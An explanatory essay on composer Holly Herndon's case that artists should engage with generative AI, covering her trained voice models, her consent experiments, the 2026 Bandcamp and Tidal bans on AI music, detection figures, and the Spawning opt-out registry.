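# Holly Herndon's case that artists should engage with AI rather than reject it

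## Who Holly Herndon is and what she means by engagement

Holly Herndon (born 1980) is an American composer and artist who lives in Berlin and has worked with artificial intelligence for about a decade. She makes most of her work with her husband, the artist Mat Dryhurst. They make art with and about generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, music or voices after learning patterns from many examples. Many painters, musicians, writers and their trade organisations reject it. They object that companies trained these systems on human work without permission, and many fear for their livelihoods. Herndon shares the concern about permission, but she thinks AI is permanent and that artists will gain more by understanding it, building with it and helping to govern it than by banning or avoiding it.

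### PROTO and Spawn

Herndon grew up singing in church choirs in East Tennessee. She earned a master's degree at Mills College in California and then a doctorate at Stanford's Center for Computer Research in Music and Acoustics. Her early records used the sounds of everyday technology. A 2011 mixtape was made of noises recorded while driving, and the album *Platform* (2015) had beats built from browser notifications and scraps of Skype calls. She told Scientific American's *This musician built an AI clone of her voice* that she had never been one to sample other people's records. When she turned to machine learning, she felt that making her own training data, the recordings from which a system learns, was like making her own instruments.

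The result was *PROTO* (2019), which came out weeks after she defended her dissertation. For the album, she, Dryhurst and the programmer Jules LaPlace built Spawn, a singing neural network (a program loosely inspired by the brain) that ran on an upgraded gaming PC. According to Vice, Spawn learned first from the couple's voices and then from those of about 300 people who agreed to perform for it. Some of this happened at "learning sessions" in the couple's Berlin home, two of which The Arts Desk's *CD* review identifies on the finished album, and some at public events that Herndon called training ceremonies. NVIDIA's *Holly Herndon* page describes one at a Berlin museum, where performers led the audience through sung and spoken exercises.

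The method behind Spawn, SampleRNN, works roughly like this:

1. The artists collect recordings. A digital recording is a long row of numbers, called samples, each giving the height of the sound wave at one instant. There are thousands of them in every second.
2. The program takes a stretch of that row and calculates how likely each possible value is to come next. At first its predictions are close to random.
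3. The program checks the prediction against the number that really came next, and nudges the network's internal settings so that the right answer would have scored higher. It repeats this across all the recordings, many times over. The trained system that results is the model.
4. To make new sound, the program picks a next number according to the model's predictions, adds it to the row, and predicts again from there.

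Training adjusts the model's settings to maximize the probability it assigns to the recordings it learns from, which is p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on. Zack Zukowski, whose duo Dadabots generated heavy metal with a modified version of SampleRNN, called this imitation in Spin's *The Artists Using Artificial Intelligence to Dream Up the Future of Music*.

Listeners can hear the procedure on the album's opening track, where a stuttering voice gets stuck on a vowel. Herndon told Spin that singers hold vowels for a long time, so after an "uh" the most likely next sample is usually more "uh". She cares so much about the recordings a model is trained on because a model of this kind has nothing else to draw on. She called Spawn an "AI baby" partly for that reason, saying in Goethe-Institut's *I see machine learning along a continuum* that its "entire worldview" came from the material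 its makers gave it.

The companies behind commercial music generators such as Suno and Udio have already collected the recordings and trained the systems, on far more music. The customer types a request and gets a song, though getting a good one can still take effort. The Atlantic's *What AI Will Do to Art* recounts how a friend of the couple's who records as Lil Internet spent many days writing and rewriting prompts for Udio. But the customer chooses none of the recordings and cannot retrain the system.

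Herndon puts most of her work into the stages that the customer never sees. She often composes music purely to train a model, and counts the dataset as part of the artwork. She and Dryhurst call this protocol art, meaning art that sets the rules or systems from which works arise. For *Starmirror*, a 2025 exhibition in Berlin, they started with a model of the music of Hildegard von Bingen, a twelfth-century abbess who wrote single-line chant. Her scores use medieval signs that leave much to the performer, and Herndon told Bauman (2025), in *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia*, that making them machine-readable meant making a lot of assumptions. She and Dryhurst added rules so that the model could produce harmony in several parts, as if Hildegard had known how to write it. Then they rearranged the output and gave it to human singers, who performed it and taught it to visitors.

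### The position in her own words

In *Rethinking creativity in the digital era*, Laura Herman asked Herndon what she says to artists who are hesitant about AI. Herman leads AI research for Adobe's creative tools, so this was a friendly setting. Herndon said she had no blanket response. She called AI "one of the most consequential technologies of our time" and said it was worth getting familiar with, even for people who do not want it in their practice. "I encourage engagement, which can take many forms," she said.

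On its own, that is a modest request, since a painter who reads up on image generators and decides never to use one has met it. Herndon sounded harsher in her January 2026 posts on X, which Stereogum (2026) collected. She said that AI is here for good and that "Avoidance will make things much worse." When people pushed back, she explained that she meant avoiding the issue rather than thinking of ways to deal with it, so she was not telling every musician to use a model.

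She also told Herman that the future of AI "isn't fixed", which is consistent with AI being here to stay if its form is still open. She has argued this way since at least 2019, when she told Spin that AI music was coming at full speed and that she wanted to create a "counter-narrative" to it. Her argument also depends on artists who take part having some influence over the form AI takes. Otherwise, its permanence would be an equally good reason to give up. Herndon argues that refusal hands the decisions to others. "We cede so much power," she told The Atlantic, when artists leave the technology industry to sort out the social contract and the future of employment.

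### Four forms of engagement

Herndon does not number the forms, but four recur in what she and Dryhurst say and do.

The least demanding form of engagement is learning how the systems work. Herndon thinks much of the reporting on AI has been inaccurate or misleading, and she wants artists to know enough to judge even the ready-made products. She says starting early forced her to face awkward questions. She told Herman that nobody had instructed her to keep other people's music out of her training set, but using it "just felt wrong."

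Another form of engagement is training one's own models, which is what Herndon is best known for and the hardest form for other artists to copy. She had a doctorate in computer music and still needed LaPlace to do much of the programming. It has since become easier. An artist can now fine-tune an existing model, or train it a little further on their own work, and Herndon points out that people can develop software by describing what they want in ordinary language.

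Engagement, for Herndon, also involves the terms on which people's data enters a model. She talks of "data manners", with the golden rule "Treat someone as you would like to be trained on." For *The Call* (2024), the couple recorded 15 choirs from across the UK, by Art Basel's count, and tried out a data trust, in which a steward manages data on behalf of the people who contributed it. The singers voted on how others could use their recordings. Herndon found that people do not want to think through every possible use, "but they like being asked." The mechanism was simpler at *Starmirror*. Dryhurst told Bauman that anyone uneasy about the microphones could keep their mouth shut, which made the work "very opt in". Visitors had a real choice, but they could make it only once. The couple were gathering the voices for a public-domain dataset, which nobody owns and anyone may use, so a visitor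 who sang gave up any say over later uses.

The last form is building public alternatives to commercial AI systems. Through Spawning, a company they co-founded, the couple released 40 million public-domain images, enough to begin training an image generator. Dryhurst told Mackay, in *Artificial Means Human-made*, that the resulting model, Public Diffusion, would be "owned by nobody and everybody". Herndon sees it as a way in for artists who have avoided AI over intellectual property concerns. The exhibitions are also part of this effort. At *Starmirror*, which moved to Düsseldorf in 2026, visitors sing with local choirs in Sunday sessions, according to Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026). Herndon told Herman that people hear "generative AI" and imagine the present internet, only "ten times worse", but that "we can design an alternative".

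### Pro-AI and pro-consent

*EX.751 Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst* (Lula, 2025), the notes to a podcast interview, opens with the quotation "We're pro-AI and we're pro-consent." The quotation goes on to say that the two positions need not exclude each other. The notes do not attribute it specifically to Herndon or Dryhurst.

On *PROTO* Herndon kept to this strictly. She used only audio recorded while making the album, and she was already warning Spin that someone could build a voice model of Aretha Franklin or Tupac and use it in ways the singer would never have approved. Her standard was opt-in, meaning that a work may be used for training only if its maker agrees first. In *‘Artificial Intelligence?’ No, Collective Intelligence*, a podcast interview, she argued for opt-in more generally, as a way for people to keep control of their work. The registry that Spawning built for the industry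 used a weaker opt-out standard, under which a work is available for training unless its maker objects.

The couple don't apply this condition to every tool they use, either. They made mural-sized landscapes with an early version of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, and The Atlantic described the family dancing to a Suno song about monster trucks and ice cream. "It's trash, but whatever," said Dryhurst. In practice, "pro-consent" describes how they treat other people's data when they train a model and what they would like the industry to do, but it doesn't mean they boycott companies that fall short.

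Herndon's complaint about Suno is mostly musical. She told Scientific American that such products sound "mid" because their makers trained them on everything or on the most average music. She also suspects that Suno adds hidden instructions that hold songs to three minutes of verse and chorus. She proposed that the company loosen the constraints, while some other musicians want Suno shut down.

### Which refusals she opposes

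People reject AI in several ways, and Herndon's quarrel is with only some of them.

Herndon's answer to Herman makes clear that her view allows artists to choose not to use AI themselves. In 2019, The Line of Best Fit reported that the singer Zola Jesus had said art is not always bound to technical innovation, and had asked why else she would train for opera when microphones exist. Herndon's position doesn't require her to disagree. Out & Back's *When Someone Tells You AI Music Is Inevitable*, a newsletter essay written against Herndon, defends the same freedom, arguing that the line between human and AI music holds whenever someone decides "for themselves, to hold it." Herndon could accept that as a point about one's own practice, but she disputes it as a forecast about music in general.

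Herndon does oppose platform bans. When the online music store Bandcamp prohibited music made "wholly or in substantial part by AI" (quoted in Ars Technica's *Bandcamp bans purely AI-generated music from its platform*, 2026), she called the rule a tourniquet, though she supports filtering out spam.

Boycotts are harder to classify as engagement or rejection. The magazine Current Affairs has committed to staying "handmade", and its *Why We're Banning AI* urges readers to make sure that every publication they support does the same. The commitment is one institution's abstention, but the appeal asks everyone to enforce a distinction that Herndon expects to disappear. She would probably object to that appeal, though her known complaint is narrower. She and Dryhurst told The Atlantic that they were irritated with artists who resented any deal with the technology industry.

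Herndon agrees with campaigners that unlicensed training is wrong, but she disagrees with the many who want copyright enforced as the remedy. She told Herman that intellectual property is important but outdated, since it protects artists in some cases and in others protects the largest companies while locking small organisations out. Dryhurst is more combative. He wrote in an ArtReview essay on AI art and consent that he had no wish to "enshrine outdated IP laws", and in conversation with Mackay he mocked the idea that progressives should now be cheering for the picture agency Getty Images.

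### The culture-war complaint

Herndon thinks the public argument has obscured these differences. *PROTO* came out before most people had heard of generative AI. She told Mackay that by the time she returned to the subject, after the pandemic and the birth of her son, it had gone from a specialist topic to "a culture war, where you choose a team". She described to Bauman people in team jerseys shouting for their side. She believes this has led many artists to experiment with AI in secret.

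She has some grounds for this. The musician Jack Antonoff has called artists who use AI "godless whores", and after the Bandcamp posts people online called Herndon a shill. Yet some of her sharpest critics do draw distinctions. The reviewer Anthony Fantano attacked her posts but, in *She Had a Bad Take*, also credited her with training models on her own sounds long before the AI craze. His suggestion that a stake in an AI start-up had biased her was out of date, because the start-up, Spawning, had closed in 2025. The German artist Hito Steyerl, who argues that art made with AI distracts from uses of the technology such as autonomous weapons, is a friend of Dryhurst's and told The Atlantic that she appreciates the couple's attempts at solutions. The couple can be combative too. Dryhurst has spoken of "moral panic" and "reactionary cope", and Herndon answered one hostile post by asking what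 its author had ever built.

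## Why she thinks bans on AI music will fail

Herndon made her fullest case against bans during a dispute that lasted only a few days. On 13 January 2026, Bandcamp announced that it would no longer carry music generated "wholly or in substantial part" by AI, and that it would prohibit using AI to impersonate other artists or styles. Bandcamp explained that fans should be able to trust the music they find on the site (Simpson, 2026, *Musicians are more than mere producers of sound*).

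Bandcamp asked users to report music that seemed to rely heavily on generative AI, but did not announce any detection software. It reserved "the right to remove any music on suspicion of being AI-generated." The music technology site CDM welcomed the ban but noted that Bandcamp had not defined "generative AI". For years CDM had covered Bandcamp releases by people who composed with chance procedures or trained their own neural networks. Herndon, who sells her music on Bandcamp, is one of them, and it was unclear whether the ban covered their work.

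She responded the next day with a joke about "putting the ban in bandcamp". She called AI music a "wicked problem", said she understood what the company was trying to do, and hoped its moderators would filter out "soundspam" and leave artists who explore AI alone. When that went down badly she posted a longer thread, the one with the word "tourniquet" in it, and then argued with people for two more days. Put in order, the posts that Stereogum collected make roughly this argument:

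1. AI models are here for good, because anyone can keep a copy.
2. Human and machine work will mix until nobody can separate them.
3. Some music made with AI has more of its maker in it than much pop music does.
4. Platforms should therefore curate and remove spam, and stop trying to sort music into human and AI.

The Atlantic described Herndon as the only prominent artist to object publicly to the ban. Two of the longer replies came from Anthony Fantano and Grayson Haver Currin, who writes the newsletter Out & Back. Dryhurst has taken her side. According to the notes for *Opinionated software*, an episode of the podcast The Culture Journalist, he argued that blanket bans are impractical and bad for artists. There is better evidence that they are bad for artists than that they are impractical.

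### Models that nobody can recall

Herndon thinks AI is permanent because of open models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. Once thousands of people have copies, no company or government can recall them all. She said in January that a Chinese open model running at home could already compete with OpenAI's GPT-5, and she expected every advanced feature of the commercial systems to reach ordinary desktops the same way.

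Neither of her critics disputes this. Fantano says he is "under no delusion" that AI music will disappear from the internet soon. Currin expects it to spread because companies will cut out musicians when doing so saves money. He calls AI music an economic inevitability but denies that it has to be an artistic one. He thinks pop will probably adopt it for the money, but that other musicians do not have to.

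Even if AI music is here to stay, a ban on one platform could still be useful, because it doesn't try to abolish AI music. Fantano compares it to a hotel that allows smoking only in some rooms. Non-smoking rooms work even though cigarettes are also here to stay. It helps, however, that smoke is easy to smell. Herndon compared the ban to a tourniquet, which does stop bleeding for a while, and objected that a hard line between human and AI is the wrong answer "long term". But she also told one person that she didn't think the ban would work.

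The streaming service Tidal has since followed Bandcamp with a ban of its own. *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks* (Houghton, 2026) reports that Tidal will start deleting wholly AI-generated tracks on 9 December 2026 and expects to finish by early 2027. Tidal had first tried tagging such tracks, and in June it said it would stop paying for them, according to *Tidal Bans AI-Generated Music* (Stereogum, 2026), but the uploads kept coming. Over the 90 days before the announcement of the ban, Tidal identified 43% of the tracks it received as wholly AI-generated.

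Tidal also traced 94% of the AI tracks in its catalogue to Suno, a commercial service, so open models currently account for a small share at most. If Suno closed, most of the supply would stop, at least until the uploaders found a substitute. Herndon would expect them to find one quickly, and she may be right, but her point about open models is still a prediction when applied to Tidal.

### What detectors can find

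The case against bans therefore depends much more on detection. Currin replies that the division holds as long as people choose to keep it, which works well for musicians, who know what they used. Out & Back extends the point to listeners, who can avoid AI music only "so long as we can still detect it". Herndon doubts that detection will stay possible for long.

People are already poor at telling AI music from human music. Freeform Portland's *Putting the “Ban” in Bandcamp* (2026) describes a study in which people heard pairs of songs and tried to pick the one made with Suno. They were right 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and 66% of the time when the two songs were similar in style. Suno had released a better model by the time the study came out. In a survey of 9,000 people commissioned by the streaming service Deezer, 97% could not tell the difference in a blind test with two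 AI songs and one human one.

Software does much better. Generators leave regular traces in the sound they produce, and a detector can learn those traces from examples of each generator's output. Deezer has used such a tool since early 2025 and has labelled fully AI-generated music for its listeners since June of that year. In the company's latest figures, which Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, sets out:

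- Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of everything delivered on peak days.
- Between January 2025 and August 2026 it detected over 42 million such tracks and kept them out of its recommendations.
- They account for only 1–3% of streams.
- Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Streaming services share out royalties according to plays, so a fraudster can upload tracks, have bots play them and collect money that would have gone to other musicians. Deezer withholds payment when it catches this.

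Uploads of AI-generated music have grown very quickly. Michigan Public (2025) reported nearly 30,000 a day in August 2025, and Music Business Worldwide's *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily* reported 60,000 for January 2026 and nearly 75,000 for April.

If Herndon meant that nobody can identify a song that came straight from a generator, the Deezer figures are strong evidence against her. But the figures cannot include tracks the detector missed, and Deezer has a reason to present the tool well because it sells it to other companies. Its researchers acknowledged in 2025 that the tool recognised only certain generators and that people could get round it. Deezer now says it has made progress on detecting music from generators the tool wasn't trained on. Music from a privately trained model, like Herndon's, would be hard for any such tool to detect, although very few of the people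 flooding these services train their own models.

It also matters when a detector mistakes human-made music for AI music. Ircam Amplify, the company behind Tidal's detector, advertises a false-positive rate below 0.02%. Tidal says its 27 million tagged tracks are 6.3% of its catalogue, so the catalogue must hold about 430 million tracks, of which some 400 million are presumably human-made. At 0.02%, the detector would wrongly flag up to 80,000 of those. That is about 0.3% of what Tidal plans to delete, which many listeners would accept, but it would mean deleting real people's records.

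### Mixed work

All of these figures concern tracks that a machine generated from start to finish, but Herndon was mostly talking about music that combines human and machine work. She said that people would use models to write songs and then "put a human filter on" them, and that artists would work generated passages into larger pieces. Suppose a band asks Suno for a song, likes the tune, and records it with its own singer and drummer. The recording contains only human performances, so it lacks the traces that a detector looks for. Herndon also raised the case of someone who posts a single song that a model produced as the last step, and asked how anyone else could tell what went into it. The uploader could have spent months on the song, and the file would not show that.

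She seems to be right, and Tidal has in effect conceded the point. Its ban covers only wholly generated recordings. Tidal allows AI as a production aid and will not act against AI-generated compositions, so the imaginary band above could release its record there. Bandcamp's rule is broader. Ars Technica read it as targeting people who type a prompt and upload the result, while allowing artists to use AI within larger human work. But "substantial part" requires somebody to judge how much of a mixed piece came from a machine. No detector in use at Deezer or Tidal is claimed to measure that, so her argument is much stronger against Bandcamp's wording than against Tidal's.

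Still, a rule can change behaviour even when nobody can check compliance. Side-Line interviewed the owner of a darkwave label for *After Bandcamp’s ‘No AI’ ban* (2026). He had several albums ready that artists had generated from prompts and then edited, arranged and mastered, and he thought some of them were indistinguishable from the label's usual releases. He shelved them because he expected listeners to argue about cheating and feared for the reputation of everyone else on the label. This gives some support to Currin's view that such a division holds as long as enough people care about it. It also supports Herndon's view that the distinction is becoming a matter of "superficial optics", since the owner thought the music itself was fine.

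### Who counts as the author

Herndon probably annoyed people most with a post claiming to have "more authorship in my models than most pop stars do in their songs". The claim is easy to defend in her own case because she composes music for her models to learn from. *AI-Generated Music* (2026), a commentary by the law firm CMS, quotes Bandcamp's general manager, Melnick, who compares prompting a song and calling yourself a musician to driving 26.2 miles and calling yourself a marathon runner. That comparison doesn't apply to the way Herndon works.

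Currin fairly objects that most music isn't made by pop stars, and that Bandcamp wasn't defending pop. A singer-songwriter who writes and plays everything isn't helped by learning that Herndon has done more than a star with ten co-writers. Herndon's claim shows that "made with AI" is a bad measure of effort, but it gives Bandcamp no reason to admit the far larger number of people who put in very little. Bandcamp could answer her by exempting artists who train their own models.

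An exception like that may already exist informally. Freeform Portland thought Herndon was an unlikely target, as was Lee Gamble, who built a choir of artificial voices for his 2023 project *Models*. Its reasoning was that both record for respected labels and have talked at length about how they use AI. Herndon wrote that a reputation built up over time "is the best filter", but newcomers don't yet have the reputation she does.

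The art world had the same fight a year earlier. In 2025 a print by Herndon and Dryhurst sold for nearly $100,000 at Christie's, in the auction house's first sale devoted entirely to AI art. The print came from a project shown at the 2024 Whitney Biennial, for which the couple had trained a model to produce fantastical figures with Herndon's ginger braids. According to The Atlantic, thousands of people signed an open letter condemning the auction. The price shows that at least one collector took the work seriously, but it has little bearing on whether the signers were right to object.

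### Filtering spam instead

Instead of a ban, Herndon wanted platforms to curate more and remove spam. She also raised the idea of flagging accounts that post "an inhuman amount of content", then worried that this might come to seem old-fashioned too. Fantano thought she had talked herself out of her only proposal. He wanted to know how Bandcamp was supposed to tell spam from everything else, and she had not offered a criterion.

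Platforms can remove spam without identifying which music is AI-generated. According to Freeform Portland, Spotify removed roughly 75 million tracks in a spam crackdown in September 2025 without requiring anyone to label AI music. Platforms can count uploads per account, look for duplicates and catch bots, all without deciding whether a person or an AI made a track. People who dislike AI music may object that these checks don't exclude successful AI acts. Sienna Rose, a soul singer who is almost certainly synthetic, had more than three million monthly listeners on Spotify in January.

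For most AI tracks, it hardly matters whether a platform uses a ban or a spam filter. Tidal found that 96% of its 27 million AI tracks had no plays in three months, so a decent spam filter would presumably catch most of what the ban will delete. The two policies differ in how they treat the other 4%, about a million tracks that people or bots did play, and music made only partly with AI.

The unplayed tracks also count against Herndon's diagnosis. She blamed the demand for "24/7 content from people", and said that we live with infinite media now. Fantano answered that uploaders were producing more than anyone had time to hear, and that it all takes up space on real servers. Nobody was demanding those 26 million tracks. Herndon's remark fits social media, where musicians feel they have to post constantly, better than it fits Tidal's catalogue. (She also noted that live performance is a separate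 economy, less exposed to cheap media.)

Fantano's other point, that listeners deserve somewhere to get away from AI, has a good deal of support. In Deezer's survey, 45% of people who stream music said they would like to filter out fully AI-generated tracks, and 80% wanted clear labels. Before the end of 2026, Deezer plans to add a switch that removes such tracks from a user's search results. This would give those listeners much of what Fantano wants while leaving the music available to everyone else, and it seems compatible with Herndon's call for curation. The switch depends on the same detectors as a ban, but a false positive does less damage because the musician stays in the catalogue.

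### How Bandcamp has used its rule

Bandcamp had an easier problem than the streaming services. It makes money when fans buy records and has no editorial playlists, so flooding it with cheap tracks earns little. But its way of finding AI music was harder to make work. CMS noted in February that the company appeared to rely on manual reporting and review, and people can hardly tell AI music from human music by ear.

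The known cases suggest that users go by other clues. Within days of the announcement, Side-Line had gathered about ten reports of deleted accounts, missing albums and pages that no longer appeared in search. Most came from social media posts, and few gave a verifiable reason. The best documented case is that of Moonvampire, a goth act from Astana, Kazakhstan. A Reddit user reported the act to Bandcamp, citing its rapid pace of releases and existing speculation on Reddit. Bandcamp replied that it had reviewed the material, found a violation and removed it. The musician says he has never used AI in his music, and that he buys beats from online marketplaces and sings over them himself. Other producers who looked at his screenshots weren't convinced, and Deezer had also flagged the act for AI use. An outsider can't determine whether the accusation is correct.

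In the summer of 2026, Boy George uploaded a pro-Israel reggae song to Bandcamp that he said he had made with AI. Stereogum's *Bandcamp Removes Boy George's AI Pro-Israel Reggae Song* (2026) reported that the company took it down and deactivated the account. Bandcamp gave no public explanation, and the song's politics had caused outrage, so the AI rule may not have been the only reason. A man who says he reported the account claims that Bandcamp confirmed a breach of its terms.

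These cases fit Dryhurst's claim that bans can hurt artists better than his claim that bans are impractical. Bandcamp can remove music, but it has more trouble showing that it removed the right music, and an artist under suspicion has no obvious way to prove they didn't use AI. Strict enforcement elsewhere has led to similar complaints. In October 2026 DistroKid, which delivers independent musicians' recordings to streaming services, took down tracks on a large scale while facing a copyright lawsuit from Universal Music Group. Houghton (2026), in *DistroKid Takedown Wave Hits Indie Artists After UMG Lawsuit*, found that some of the affected artists say they did nothing wrong.

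### Energy and money

Currin also objects to AI on environmental grounds. He wrote that American data centres could use as much power this year as 40% of the country's homes, and that customers were paying for their construction through utility bills whether they wanted AI or not. Herndon replied to similar complaints on X that AI "is not destroying the earth" and that data centres are efficient. She added that training her own models takes much less energy than playing a video game. That may well be true of her models, which are small, but it is little evidence about Suno's models or the total energy use that worries Currin. She granted that a "gold rush" combined with bad local policy can cause problems. Whether AI uses too much electricity doesn't affect whether a ban on AI music can work.

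Fantano's charge that a stake in Spawning had biased Herndon was out of date, since the company had already closed. Investors had put $3 million into it, but its main product helped people keep their work out of training data, which is an unlikely thing for an AI promoter to sell. Herndon still has a weaker conflict of interest, because she has built her career on art made with AI, she sells that art, and a rule like Bandcamp's could one day take away a place to sell it. Her claims about detection are therefore worth checking against someone else's numbers.

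## Whether taking part gives artists power over AI

Bandcamp's ban affects what Bandcamp sells, but not how AI companies collect training data or whether they pay for it. Herndon wants artists to help set those terms. She told The Atlantic that artists "cede so much power" by staying out, and added that "it should be on all of us."

Taking part gives artists power only if AI companies concede something to the artists who talk to them. It also matters whether artists who refuse to take part can apply pressure in other ways, such as through courts and parliaments.

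Dryhurst told Meier, in *Who Shapes Culture*, that critics of AI repeat easy talking points that people in the industry ignore, so the companies operate with "relative unaccountability". He also thinks whoever designs a platform's rules has more influence over culture than anyone who posts on it. He and Herndon tested both ideas through Spawning, which they founded in 2022 with the data scientist Jordan Meyer and the software engineer Patrick Hoepner.

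### How the registry worked

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion learned from datasets that contain no images. LAION-5B, which a non-profit compiled, is a list of 5.85 billion web addresses with captions, and anyone who trains a model on it has to download the pictures from those addresses. As Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains, an artist can't look through such a list to see whether their work is in it. Spawning's website, Have I Been Trained?, made that possible:

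1. An artist searched the site, for example by uploading one of their pictures, and saw matching images from the dataset.
2. The artist picked out their own works and marked each one as opted out. In the first round, Spawning reviewed the claims by hand.
3. Spawning added the web addresses of those works to its Do Not Train registry, which developers' software could query automatically.
4. A developer preparing to train a model compared its own list of addresses with the registry and left out the matches.

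The last step was voluntary, and it applied only to future models because Spawning could not remove a picture from a model already trained on it. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* argued that developers should check for objections when they train a model, since they may download the pictures months or years after someone compiled the list, and artists may have objected in the meantime.

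### Who opted out

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said in December 2022 that it would honour the registry when it trained version 3. By the 3 March 2023 deadline, Spawning had collected about 80 million opt-outs. The Decoder's *Artists remove 80 million images from Stable Diffusion 3 training data* put this at roughly 3% of the images Stable Diffusion used.

Individual artists using the website accounted for only about 40,000 of the opt-outs, or fewer than one in 2,000, as the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan pointed out in *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It's not enough*. Platforms such as Shutterstock and ArtStation registered the rest in bulk, in some cases by excluding their users' images by default.

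The registry later grew to about 2 billion web addresses, according to *Public Domain 12M* (Meyer, Padgett and colleagues, 2024). The Atlantic's figure of at least 2 billion opt-out "requests" is probably the same number. The total is a poor measure of how many artists objected, since one platform can add millions of addresses at once.

Kapoor and Narayanan mainly objected that opting out makes artists do unpaid work to protect themselves from someone else's business. They estimated that opting out 100 million images at a minute each, with artists' time valued at $15 an hour, would cost $25 million, about a quarter of what Stability AI had raised by then. Bulk registrations cost far less, but an artist without a platform to act for them still had to learn about the registry and opt out by hand. Kapoor and Narayanan blamed the developers for this and explicitly did not blame the artists who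 built the tool.

Copies are a harder problem because the registry listed web addresses, so a painting that its maker had opted out on ArtStation could still enter a dataset from a fan's blog. The composer Ed Newton-Rex, who resigned from Stability AI in 2023 over its position on copyright, makes this central to his case against opt-outs, along with the fact that most people never hear of them. Better software would not have solved either problem, but an opt-in rule would. Herndon has argued for opt-in herself, so the registry looks like a compromise that companies might accept.

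### Stability's promise and Spawning's closure

Dryhurst knew the registry couldn't bind anyone. He told VentureBeat in 2022 that Spawning had "no false confidence" about complete enforcement, because anyone can scrape the web. But he expected a few large organisations to make most of the models people use, and he didn't see why they would refuse to honour a ready-made list.

Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, presented the concession as optional from the start. He said the company saw no legal reason for it, and that he was curious how models trained on different data would turn out. Stability AI (2023) repeated the promise to the US Congress that May. The company released Stable Diffusion 3 in 2024, but there appears to be no public audit of whether the company removed the opted-out works from the training data. Artists can't easily check, because a finished model doesn't come with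 a list of its training images.

Other large developers did not join. When Kapoor and Narayanan wrote, OpenAI, Google and Midjourney offered artists no way to opt out. In May 2024 OpenAI announced its own tool, Media Manager, which would recognise copyrighted works and record their makers' wishes. OpenAI had not released it seven months later, according to RightsTech's *OpenAI failed to deliver the opt-out tool it promised by 2025* (2025).

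Spawning closed in 2025, according to The Atlantic. The catalogue entry *Spawning Do Not Train Registry* lists the last update as September 2025 and describes the public site as under maintenance, which is consistent with that date but doesn't prove it. Herndon still called Spawning "our organization" when she spoke to Herman, and Meyer still advises the couple, so the collaboration seems to have continued after the business closed.

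Dryhurst thought AI companies had been "justifiably uneasy" about adopting standards from small groups "who may disappear in a year or two". Spawning lasted about three years, which supports their concern. Herndon acknowledged to Herman that tools like these "require either government enforcement or widespread adoption". Taking part let the couple propose a standard, but they couldn't make developers use Spawning's list, even with a working product, $3 million from investors and meetings with industry leaders that they had found promising.

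European law might have changed that. The EU lets companies mine copyrighted works for commercial purposes unless the rights holder has objected, and Open Future's *AI and Creative Labor* called Spawning the first large-scale attempt to use this rule. But the EU had no standard way for artists to register an objection, and Open Future, which campaigns for a digital commons, considers this the main weakness of the European system. Spawning had also proposed ai.txt, a file in which website owners state their wishes about AI training. IPTC's */ai.txt* found that four of the 502 news publishers surveyed used it.

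### What the choirs wanted

The couple had far more control over *The Call*, where they composed the songs, chose the singers and helped to train the models. The organisers tried to give some of that control to the choirs. *My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice* (Ding, Jäger et al., 2024) describes how Ding, as an independent data steward, explained the training process to singers over Zoom and then surveyed them. Only 4% were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model on their voices for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so later. A single yes-or-no question about AI training would have missed this difference, and a registry like Spawning's records little more than a yes or no.

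The singers also cared more about credit for their choir (92%) than for themselves (34%). Some found it "dehumanising" to hear their singing called "data".

In a separate online poll, singers voted on about 20 statements about who should be allowed to use the recordings. About 80% supported sharing them for non-commercial purposes if users credited the choirs and shared their own work under the same terms. Voters fell into three groups by opinion, two of which were wary of commercial use. But only 37 of the hundreds of singers voted. Herndon overstated the turnout when she told Herman that "everyone voted", though the low turnout fits her remark about people not wanting to think through the details.

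As a result of the vote, the Serpentine, the London gallery that commissioned the work, set up a legal entity to hold the recordings and enforce the singers' terms. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* says that the standard licence forbids commercial use and that companies must negotiate separately for a commercial licence. This doesn't match Herndon's statement to Herman that "most recordings" from these projects went into the public domain. She may have been counting *Starmirror*, whose recordings were meant for a public-domain dataset from the start.

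Participation clearly gave the choirs some power, probably more than any artist got from Spawning's registry. That power depended on a public gallery, several lawyers, a paid steward and two artists who wanted to share control. Herndon told Art Basel in 2024 that the approach could be extended to other kinds of data if the experiment worked. Ding and colleagues are more cautious and leave open the question of how to manage it for datasets with many more contributors.

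*Starmirror* dropped the voting and made the recording sessions public. Dryhurst told Meier that thousands of people in Berlin chose to sing and that only two or three concerns came up. He took this as a sign that the public is more curious about AI than headlines suggest. But people who visit an exhibition about AI and agree to sing in it hardly represent the public, and because they gave only a few minutes of group singing, they had less to lose than an illustrator whose whole portfolio is in LAION-5B.

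### Images that need no permission

Spawning's other project avoided the problem of consent by using only public-domain images and images whose makers had waived their rights. *Announcing Source.Plus* argued that conscientious developers and the communities most affected by AI were "the very groups that need to be steering its evolution", but that their objection to training on copyrighted work kept them from taking part. It argued that a dataset without such work would let them do so.

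People quote two sizes for this dataset, 40 million images before filtering and 12 million after. Spawning gathered about 38 million images, which it often rounded up to 40 million: 23.1 million from museums, libraries and archives, 11.3 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3.2 million from the nature site iNaturalist. These made up the searchable collection, Source.Plus. Spawning then removed scanned pages of text, duplicates, tiny images and the half that scored lowest for visual appeal. The remaining 12.4 million became Public Domain 12M, which is ready for training and free to download.

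Meyer and colleagues checked all the addresses against the Do Not Train registry and found no matches. The AI company Hugging Face ran the same check on Conceptual Captions, a popular older dataset, and found that 25.4% of the addresses had been opted out. Writing captions for about 29 million of the pictures took eight specialised processors roughly 18 days, which a small organisation can afford.

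The collection has gaps that more money wouldn't easily fill. Digitised public-domain images are mostly old and mostly Western, so a model trained on them will learn much more about engravings than about contemporary life. Spawning intended to train such a model, Public Diffusion, but its page on Hugging Face, where developers share their work, lists five datasets and no public models. The couple have given other people the materials for an alternative image generator, but artists waiting for one still can't download it from that page.

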